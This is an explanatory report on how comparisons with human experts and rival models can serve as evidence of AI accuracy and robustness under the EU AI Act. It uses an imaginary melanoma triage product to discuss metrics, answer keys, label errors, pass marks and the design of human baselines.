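# Comparisons with human experts and other models as regulatory evidence of AI accuracy and robustness

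## What does the law require a provider to show?

Laws in several fields require the makers of AI systems to show that a system is accurate and robust before they sell it. Makers often do this by running the system on a set of test cases, giving the same cases to human experts or other AI models, and reporting how the results compare. How much such a comparison proves depends on the cases, the people or models included, and how closely the test resembles the setting where the product will be used. Regulators of medical devices, face recognition and automated driving faced this question before the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, raised it for many kinds of AI at once.

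An imaginary company sells a skin-lesion triage system. A general practitioner photographs a suspicious mole, and the software recommends referring the patient urgently, referring them routinely or reassuring them. The company claims in its brochure that the system "performs as well as dermatologists" and "beats competing models".

A regulator can learn little from either sentence as it stands. The first does not specify which dermatologists the company tested, what they saw or what they had to decide. A dermatologist in a clinic can feel the lesion, ask how long it has been there and take a biopsy. If the company's dermatologists only looked at photographs on a screen, the result does not show how the product compares with dermatologists in a clinic. The second sentence only ranks five systems, and the best of them could still be poor. Neither sentence mentions the patients of general practitioners,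 for whom the company sells the product.

### The basic terms

Both claims rest on a test set, a collection of cases that the developers kept out of the system's training so they could test it on new ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems on equal terms. A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks as the system. A cross-model comparison compares the system with other models on the same tasks, either by total score or answer by answer. The company needs a human baseline for its first claim and a cross-model comparison for its second, and it may have used one benchmark for both.

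Article 3 of the Act defines the legal terms, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current wording. The provider, which in the example is the company, is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally under their own authority, such as the general practitioner's surgery. A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements before sale. A notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for the work, carries out some of these checks.

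The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional or sales material. So if the company's brochure presents the software as a substitute for a dermatologist's opinion while the instructions describe an aid for sorting referrals, an assessor has grounds to hold the company to the brochure as well.

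### Accuracy as fitness for the task

The Act requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The second covers AI systems that are products under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if the relevant law requires a third-party check before sale. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) use a melanoma detector as their example and expect it to fall into the second group as a medical device.

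The central provision is Article 15(1), which requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system so that it reaches "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and performs consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle (*Article 15*, European Commission's online edition of the Act).

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues trace the legal meaning of "accuracy" to the request in which the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the Act. There the Commission defines accuracy as "the capability of the AI system to perform the task" for which its makers designed it, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Readers trained in machine learning are likely to assume the statistical meaning. The two can differ widely when a disease is rare.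 Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin-cancer app whose makers claim 99.8% accuracy, and point out that software which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population. Such software would have no accuracy in the Act's sense, because it would never detect a melanoma.

Under Article 8(1), in the European Commission's *Article 8*, the "appropriate" level depends on the system's intended purpose, the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI, and the provider's own risk management. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, ties accuracy and robustness in particular to the intended purpose and the state of the art.

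The reference to the state of the art gives the brochure's second claim some legal relevance. If competing systems catch many more melanomas with the same number of false alarms, the company will find it hard to argue that its own accuracy is appropriate. But outperforming competitors does not prove that accuracy is appropriate, because every product in the category may be too weak for the intended purpose.

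The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness, so comparisons with human experts or rival systems are attractive as evidence. This is usual in EU product law, where legislators state the result they want and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these European standards, and once they are cited in the Official Journal, providers who follow them gain a presumption of conformity. The standards for accuracy are still in preparation. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says a general criterion is hard to derive because one article covers so many techniques and uses that the criterion could easily be useless for some of them.

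Article 15(2) offers another partial remedy by requiring the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone is developing such benchmarks, and they doubt that benchmarks could determine which errors are acceptable in which setting. They also worry that a provider without guidance may submit the kind of evaluation its engineers already know how to do. Machine learning researchers mostly run evaluations to compare models, whereas the Act requires an evaluation of one application in the setting where people will use it.

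### Robustness and consistent performance

The Act does not define robustness, so the working definition here is the stability of a stated aspect of performance under stated changes in inputs or conditions. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, especially those that come from interaction with people or other systems. On its face, this is stricter than the "appropriate level" of robustness required by Article 15(1), and the article does not reconcile the two.

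*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) separates robustness from cybersecurity by what causes the errors. Robustness concerns accidental causes, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different, and a model trained on the old images starts to err. For the triage system, the cause might be a new phone camera or a dim consulting room. Deliberate manipulation, such as an image altered to fool the software, falls under cybersecurity and Article 15(5), even though engineers call resistance to it "adversarial robustness". A provider who files a robustness study therefore has to make clear which of the two it covers.

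The provider can meet part of the duty through the system's design. Article 15(4) mentions backup and fail-safe plans, and the triage software could, for instance, decline to grade a blurred photograph and tell the doctor to refer the patient. The same paragraph requires providers of systems that go on learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs. The triage system could easily have this problem. If only the patients it flags go on to have a biopsy, and the company retrains the software on biopsy results, the retraining data will leave out the melanomas the software missed.

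Nolte and colleagues list several points that the legislators left open. The legislators did not define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle", so the text does not establish how much decline a provider may tolerate, or for how long. They also did not explain what part accuracy plays in measuring robustness. A provider might report how far accuracy drops when the photographs get darker, but the article does not prescribe this or any other method. The duties apply to whole AI systems, whereas most technical research evaluates models. A company that shows its triage model to be better than five others has tested only one component of the system, which also includes the software that crops the picture, the cut-off above which a lesion counts as urgent, and the screen on which the doctor reads the advice.

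A single comparison on one test set cannot establish whether a system meets Article 15(4). Software and dermatologists may be equally accurate on a thousand sharp photographs but differ in accuracy on blurred ones, and the results from the sharp photographs would not reveal that difference.

### What the provider must put in writing

The Act contains no pass mark, but Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to tell the deployer what level of accuracy and robustness the provider tested and validated, what level to expect, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could change it. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used, and specifications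 for the input data.

The claim "performs as well as dermatologists" does not provide this information. A doctor who reads it does not learn which metric the company used, whether the result holds for dark skin or elderly patients, or how a poor photograph affects it. According to the Commission's text of Recital 74, providers should also communicate performance clearly, understandably and without misleading statements. A recital is not strictly binding, but an assessor can use it to interpret the articles.

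The second document is the technical documentation, from which authorities and notified bodies judge compliance. Under the European Commission's *Annex IV* it must describe:

- the validation and testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the data
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, with an explanation of why they suit this system
- the accuracy for specific persons or groups, and the overall level expected in relation to the intended purpose
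- the test logs and all test reports, with dates and the signatures of those responsible

On a plain reading, the word "all" in the last item means that a company that ran four comparisons with dermatologists and advertised only the one it won must still file the other three. The requirement to justify the metrics also helps an assessor, because the company must explain in writing why the figure on which it matched the dermatologists is the one that matters for triage. Smaller companies may now use a simplified form for this documentation, and notified bodies must accept it.

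### Who checks the evidence

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out two routes for conformity assessment, and which one applies depends on the kind of system. Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body. Under the route in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, meaning its organised procedures for design, development and testing. The notified body then keeps the quality management system under surveillance.

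| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, including medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

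For many high-risk uses, nobody outside the company sees the comparison before the product goes on sale. For example, a provider of software that ranks job applicants can test it against human recruiters, decide that the result is sufficient, and start selling the software.

The triage system is in the last row. Its provider follows the procedure of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and that single assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15. Article 8(2) allows the provider to include its AI testing and paperwork in the files it already keeps under device law. The result covers only the system as assessed, so the provider needs a new assessment if it later makes a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, the provider doesn't need a new assessment for changes it described in advance and had assessed at the start.

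### The new dates, and what changed for medical devices

The dates in the table were set recently. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

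For existing products, the delay can be much longer than the dates in the table imply. If a system was already on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. If the company starts selling its triage system in July 2028 and does not change the design, it may never have to satisfy Article 15 for that version, although device law applies throughout. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

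The legislators also changed how the Act interacts with product law by moving machinery into Section B of Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Medical devices stayed in Section A. Based on the provisional deal, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* had predicted that they would remain subject to both the Act and product law.

That double burden could shrink, however. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where providers of AI products may be excused from particular duties because the product's own law already gives equivalent or better protection. The acts can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including those on accuracy and robustness, but may not lower the overall level of protection. Until the Commission adopts them, the company cannot know whether it will be responsible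 for its system's accuracy under Article 15, device law or both.

Two smaller changes affect the evidence. Notified bodies for medical devices may assess the AI requirements under their existing status if authorities have checked that they are competent to do so, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force. That period ends in January 2028, about half a year before the requirements for devices begin. The European Parliament and Council also allowed these products to be tested in real-world conditions before sale under the Act's existing scheme, subject to safeguards and other law on such testing. A company that has only compared its software with dermatologists on stored photographs could use the scheme to try it in real clinics.

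A separate reform of medical device law could still change this arrangement. The Commission proposed it on 16 December 2025 (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*), and the Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, a German association of businesses that test and certify products, warned that the reform could remove medical devices from the AI Act altogether (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos*, 2026).

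## How is an answer marked right, and how good is good enough?

Whichever law covers the triage system, its provider will have to state the system's accuracy as a number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any such number: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them on data that represent the intended use, and what level is acceptable. The same software can pass or fail depending on these choices. All four also depend on having a list of correct answers, and a reliable list is hard to obtain for skin lesions.

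### Counting errors

A test of the triage system puts each lesion into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are melanomas that the software flags, and false negatives (FN) are melanomas that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless moles that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless moles that it clears. The common metrics are ratios of the counts in these groups.

Suppose 20 people in a group of 10,000 have melanoma. One program always answers "no". Another has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%.

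| Metric | Formula | Always "no" | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 99.8% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined, as it flags nobody | 1.8% |

The detector finds 18 of the 20 melanomas but raises 998 false alarms, so its accuracy is almost ten percentage points lower than that of the program that finds none. Accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless referral, though few doctors or patients would consider them equally bad.

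Precision depends heavily on how common the disease is. If half the lesions in a test set were melanomas, the same detector would have a precision of 90% instead of 1.8%. Developers often add extra melanomas to test sets to have enough to count, so a doctor reading a precision figure needs to know what share of the test cases had the disease.

### Balancing one error against another

The triage software gives each photograph a score and flags those above a cut-off. If the provider lowers the cut-off, the software catches more melanomas but also raises more false alarms. The provider therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer melanomas.

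Many providers report a single combined figure instead. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 90% for the detector above. The F1 score, which is 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), is only 3.5% for the same detector on the same people. A third figure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless mole. It summarises performance across all possible cut-offs, but the doctor will use the product at only one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting metrics separately, because an outsider can't easily work out from a combined score which errors the provider was willing to accept.

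The provider can also state the trade-off openly as a weight, *U*, the number of false alarms that count as much as one missed melanoma. The program that always answers "no" has a total penalty of 20*U*, and the detector has a penalty of 2*U* + 998. The detector is better only if *U* is greater than about 55. Most people would probably set *U* far higher, but testing cannot determine the right value. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some ethicists reject this kind of comparison altogether, since it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

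### Measuring on the right cases

A metric only predicts performance in use if the test cases resemble the cases the product will be used on. Developers usually try to ensure this with stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the test set as in the full dataset. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set can have the right shares of women and of Black patients but include hardly any Black women, and the provider would then know little about how the software performs for them.

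Test data can also contain repeated cases. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that when several photographs come from one patient, it may be better to split the data by patient than by image, so that the test measures performance on new patients. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) looked for such problems in six collections of skin images that researchers use for testing, and dermatologists confirmed that they contained near duplicates and wrong labels.

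The size of the test set also affects how precise the result is. Finding 18 of 20 melanomas gives a sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. Analysts often estimate such an interval by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the test set many times from the existing cases and recording how much the result varies, but this can't make up for patients who were never in the data.

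### Where the correct answers come from

The reference standard is the source of the answers that graders treat as correct. It can be an outcome, such as a biopsy result or the patient's health some years later. It can also be the opinion of a single expert, a majority vote among several, or the decision of a panel with an adjudicator to settle disagreements.

For melanoma, the usual standard is a biopsy, which depends on a pathologist's judgement of the tissue. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) tested how far these judgements agree. Eight experienced pathologists independently reviewed slides of 792 suspicious lesions removed at eight German hospitals, and classified each as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or other. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five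 agreed on 90.9%. They disagreed most about early, non-invasive melanomas, and were unanimous on only ten of 73.

In the remaining 72 cases, the most experienced of the eight pathologists decided the diagnosis. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and non-invasive melanoma less often, than any of the others, so a different adjudicator could have produced a different answer key. For this reason, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) that an adjudicator's label should count as one more opinion.

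The panel disagreed with the original hospital diagnosis in 14.9% of cases. The hospital may have been right in some of these cases, because the panel lacked some of the special stains and clinical information that hospital pathologists can use. Still, a company that takes its labels from routine pathology reports should expect a noticeable share of them to be open to dispute.

Labels from dermatologists alone would be weaker still. The dermatologists who had examined these patients disagreed with the panel in a third of cases, and in 35 cases the panel found a melanoma that had not been the dermatologist's main diagnosis. But biopsy doesn't cover every lesion, because surgeons only remove those that look suspicious. The triage company has no tissue to examine for the many moles that a general practitioner would leave alone, so it would have to follow those patients over time.

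### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make a reference standard look more reliable than it is. If two doctors each refer 10% of patients entirely at random, they will still agree on 82% of them, mostly by both saying no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the two doctors agreed on 91% of patients, their kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

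Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscopy technique for breast cancer surgery, two pathologists agreed on whether a tumour was present in 97.3% of 146 evaluations, with a kappa of 0.942. They agreed on whether the image contained artefacts in 84.2% of evaluations, but kappa was only 0.355. One answer about artefacts was evidently much more common than the other, so chance alone would have produced agreement in about three quarters of evaluations.

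Haggenmüller and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters, and obtained 0.70 overall but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, specialists at a melanoma unit re-examined 121 cases from other centres. They agreed with the original pathologists on melanoma with a kappa of 0.48, and changed five diagnoses from harmless mole to melanoma. An assessor who sees "biopsy-confirmed" in a provider's file therefore has reason to ask how many pathologists read each slide and how well they agreed.

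### When experts supply the only truth

Suppose the company has no biopsies and uses one dermatologist's opinions as the answer key. She labels 100 photographs and gets 90 right. A perfect system would disagree with her on the other ten and score 90%, while a system that copied all her mistakes would score 100%. She would also score 100%, because her labels are the answer key, so no system could outscore her.

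A partial remedy is to compare each expert with the labels given by the others. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) did this for both the dermatologists and the models, using cases labelled by three dermatologists. This stops experts from grading themselves, but the remaining dermatologists still decide which answer counts as correct. Only 78 of the 716 cases with three sets of labels were suitable, and those were harder than the excluded cases, with lower average confidence among the dermatologists.

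Disagreement among experts can also make a weak system look like an expert. Elangovan and colleagues model an expert's answer as the toss of a biased coin. If a share $p_d$ of experts gives the majority answer, another expert from the same group should match it with probability $p_d$, which is also that expert's expected accuracy. When nine in ten experts agree, a further expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100. When only six in ten agree, the chance is about 1 in 60,000. The expert's expected score is then 60%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing between two possible answers.

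Elangovan and colleagues checked the model on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, and about 63% of the time when they split three to two. In spotting medical support devices, these three radiologists beat GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 by more than 22 F1 points on the unanimous cases, but the AI models scored slightly higher on the split cases. A pooled score could hide how far behind the models were on the unanimous cases, and Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement.

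Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a way to show that a model beats the average human labeller without knowing the true answers. Two labellers who are both right must agree, so the rate at which labellers agree limits how accurate they can be on average. If being right on a case makes it no less likely that a colleague is right too, then:

$$\text{average human accuracy} \le \sqrt{\text{average agreement between pairs}}$$

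If labellers agree with each other on 81% of cases, their average accuracy is at most 90%. If a model matches the majority label on 93% of a large set of cases, and one further assumption holds, the model's true accuracy is at least 93%, which is higher than the average labeller's.

That further assumption is demanding because it requires the model to give the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one when the majority label is wrong. With only two answers, melanoma or not, the model would have to be right in more than half of the cases that most doctors got wrong. A model that learned from similar doctors' labels could easily repeat their mistakes. The method can support a claim of superiority when biopsies are unavailable, but only if the provider has independent reason to believe the assumption. Even then, it doesn't show whether the model is better than the best labeller.

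### Mistakes in the answer key

Answer keys also contain plain errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for them in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a model's confident predictions, and five paid online workers checked each flagged label. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with about 6% in the image collection ImageNet and 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

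These estimates are probably low, because the algorithm misses errors that follow a pattern. A model trained on a recurring mistake learns it as the rule, so the algorithm doesn't flag it. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven people spent about two years checking a collection of scanned documents and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. The same kind of algorithm estimated an error rate of 2% to 6% and found fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels.

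Recent medical tests also contain faulty questions or answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 answers in a test of medical calculations as likely errors. In one case, GPT-4 appeared to have mistaken a haemoglobin value for an albumin value when extracting data for the answer key. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an AI auditor found fault with 125 of 612 medical exam questions, though most of the 612 were questions on which leading models disagreed or all models had failed. Removing the 125 raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three percentage points and hardly changed their ranking.

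Northcutt and colleagues likewise found that correcting the labels did not change the order of models on ImageNet. Label errors thus seem to undermine claims about a level of accuracy, such as the one the provider must declare under the AI Act, more than claims about which model is better. But Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger models reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and calculated that a moderately higher share of mislabelled images would rank the wrong model first.

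According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), benchmark developers sometimes unintentionally carry over errors from older datasets and include questions that have no single best answer. They may also build a "hard" test by keeping the items that existing models got wrong. This concentrates label errors, because a model that correctly answers a mislabeled item is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this effect in image tests.

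The clearest examples of benchmarks wrongly marking models down come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. The physicists attributed only 19 to the model, 194 to the question or reference solution, and 95 to the grading. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. After the corrections, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

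On four of the six benchmarks, including this one, the physicists reviewed only questions on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. They would not have noticed if it had matched a faulty key on any other question, so the review was much more likely to raise the model's score than to lower it.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 50 unpublished research calculations supplied by experts, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web and run code. The team had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When it went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's answers in every case.

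The physicists could settle these disputes because anyone with the right training can redo a calculation. There is no calculation to redo for a photograph of a mole, so the closest equivalent is to have more pathologists re-read the biopsy slide. Rechecking only the disputed cases would favour the system, as with the physics benchmarks, so the company should also have pathologists review a sample of the cases where the system and the key agree, without telling them what the system answered. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a test written by mathematicians, many of whom revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. This can remove real mistakes, but the key is then no longer fully independent of the systems it grades.

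### Setting the pass mark

Once the company has a metric, a test set and a trustworthy answer key, it still has to decide what result is good enough. It could require its system to match the average expert, since patients usually see an ordinary specialist rather than the best in the country. But experts vary, so the average depends on who takes part. In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven observers judged from magnified images whether each of 184 melanomas had become invasive, and their accuracy against the pathology report ranged from 67.4% to 76.1%. A system that scored 75% would have been more accurate than the average observer but less accurate than the best.

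Requiring a system to match the best expert protects patients from a mediocre standard, but it may keep out a system that would improve on the care most of them get. Parity with the best expert is also hard to measure, because on 184 cases each observer's score is uncertain by several points, and the top observer may partly have been lucky.

Clinicians disagree about how well an AI tool should perform. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents from four specialties wanted an AI screening tool to be better than the average specialist. Among the dermatologists, 20.6% wanted it to be better than the best specialist.

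A dermatologist may not be the right comparator for the triage system. At present, general practitioners use their own judgement to decide whom to refer, and those patients then wait for an appointment. Software that is less accurate than a dermatologist could still improve on that procedure. Comparison with the existing procedure shows whether patients would be better or worse off than now, but if the existing service is poor, a product can pass and still be poor. The comparison is also impossible where the AI does something that nobody did before. A company that claims its product matches a comparator of any kind must also decide in advance how large a shortfall still counts as a match, as in non-inferiority testing.

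The alternative is an absolute limit on harm. A health service might accept at most one missed melanoma and 300 needless referrals per 10,000 people. If 20 of those people had melanoma, the system would need a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of about 97%. The detector in the table meets neither requirement, and it would still fail if it had beaten every dermatologist in the study. Such a limit doesn't depend on which experts are chosen for comparison. But somebody has to justify the figures, and overly strict ones can exclude a product that is safer than current practice.

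Uncertainty complicates all of these rules. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask how much of the plausible range of a result should lie above the threshold. If the company needs a sensitivity of 85% and its system found 18 of 20 melanomas, the measured 90% passes, but the lower end of the plausible range, about 70%, does not. A cautious assessor would ask for more melanomas in the test. The provider must also decide whether the system has to meet the threshold on every metric and for every relevant group of patients, or whether a strong result on one metric or group can make up for a weak result on another.

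### How the role changes the answer

The right threshold depends on what happens after the system makes a mistake. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a general practitioner to spot suspicious lesions. They argue that the AI should perform better than dermatologists if it replaces their checks, but that a lower level may be enough if it only supplements visits to the general practitioner.

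Triage software can fall on either side of that line. If it only decides who sees a dermatologist first, a missed melanoma leads to a delay. But the company's system can also recommend reassuring the patient, who may then not see a specialist at all. For those patients the software in effect replaces the dermatologist, and its sensitivity has to be judged on that basis.

Software used as a second reader, checking cases alongside a doctor, can be useful even if it is less accurate than the doctor. Suppose the doctor catches 80% of melanomas and the software 70%, and they make their mistakes independently. If either can trigger a referral, together they catch 94%. If the software misses every melanoma that the doctor misses, it adds no detections. False alarms also add up. If each has a specificity of 90% and their errors are independent, the pair would correctly clear only 81% of harmless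 moles. The clinicians in the survey nevertheless set a higher bar for this kind of support than for screening, with 80.1% wanting it to outperform the average specialist. They may have felt that a specialist gains little from advice worse than their own judgment.

People also judge the same error differently depending on whether a human or an AI makes it. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, 44 staff of a Danish radiology department accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from humans reading knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, but only 6.8% from AI. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were also more forgiving of radiologists than of AI. Two of them reasoned that a radiologist may miss a few cancers in a day, whereas an AI system can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is in use,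 which is an argument for requiring a widely sold product to do better than radiologists rather than just match them.

Patients with macular disease, an eye condition, had different priorities in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked, and much less about whether a human or an AI made the decision. These studies are small and cover different diseases, and none can establish the correct threshold for a melanoma product. But they show that engineers who set a threshold are choosing between values that the people affected disagree about.

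Opinions may also change once people experience the errors. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, before British radiology staff used software that prioritised chest X-rays, they expected it to raise too many alarms and said they preferred false alarms to missed disease. After working with it, few found the number of false alarms acceptable.

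## How is a fair comparison with human experts designed?

Once the triage company has chosen its metric, answer key and pass mark, it needs to test dermatologists for comparison with the software. How they are recruited, what instructions they receive and how long they may look at each photograph can change their score by more than the difference between their score and the software's.

Readers can rarely check how testers produced a published human baseline. In *Position*, a paper on human baselines in AI testing, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew up a framework and a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines, and used the checklist to review 115 of them. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between humans and AI reliably.

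In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 101 reports introducing benchmarks that test how AI models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for the humans, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues add that researchers may have collected these baselines carefully, but an assessor can't check procedures they didn't report.

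*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. The triage company could put the same information in its technical documentation.

### Three different experiments

The company can run the software alone on a set of photographs and show the same photographs to dermatologists. The claim "performs as well as dermatologists" requires this experiment.

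It can also have doctors judge photographs with and without the software's advice, which tests whether the software improves their decisions. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes this as a common way to evaluate products meant to assist clinicians. The doctors should be general practitioners, because they will use the product. Accurate software may not help if doctors ignore it or already know what it tells them. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI assistance modestly improved the readers' AUROC and shortened their reading time, but did not significantly change their diagnostic accuracy.

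A study can also ask experts to grade what the software produces, such as a draft referral letter. This is useful when many outputs are acceptable, but it only shows that experts approve of the letter. They may approve of a fluent letter even when the software has wrongly called a melanoma harmless.

### Choosing the experts

The company should define "dermatologist" before recruiting. It might choose certified specialists practising in the EU who assess moles every week, then invite a random sample of them. Volunteers from the hospital that supplied the photographs would be easier to find, but they may be better than typical specialists, or more used to that hospital's patients and cameras.

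The mix of seniority matters too. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, 17 radiologists read 500 cases. Nine were residents, who are still in training, and only four were consultants. A product could match the average of such a group and still do worse than the consultants, so the provider should report results for each level of experience.

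Testers also need rules for excluding people. Kang and colleagues rejected participants who could not finish the session in time, and everyone they kept had failed at most two of eight attention checks. Such rules filter out careless answers, but a company that writes them after seeing the scores could use them to remove the doctors who beat its software.

### Giving both sides the same task

Kang and colleagues measured how much viewing conditions affect human accuracy. In their main study, 120 people answered two-choice questions about 960 images. Some images appeared for 80 milliseconds and others for as long as the participant wanted, and the question came either before or after the image. Among the online participants, accuracy was 66.9% when they glimpsed the image and then read the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and took their time. The gap was 24 points on one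 benchmark.

How the AI models compared with people also depended on the test condition. Of 20 models, 13 outscored the people who had only glimpsed the images, but just six outscored those who knew the question and had unlimited time.

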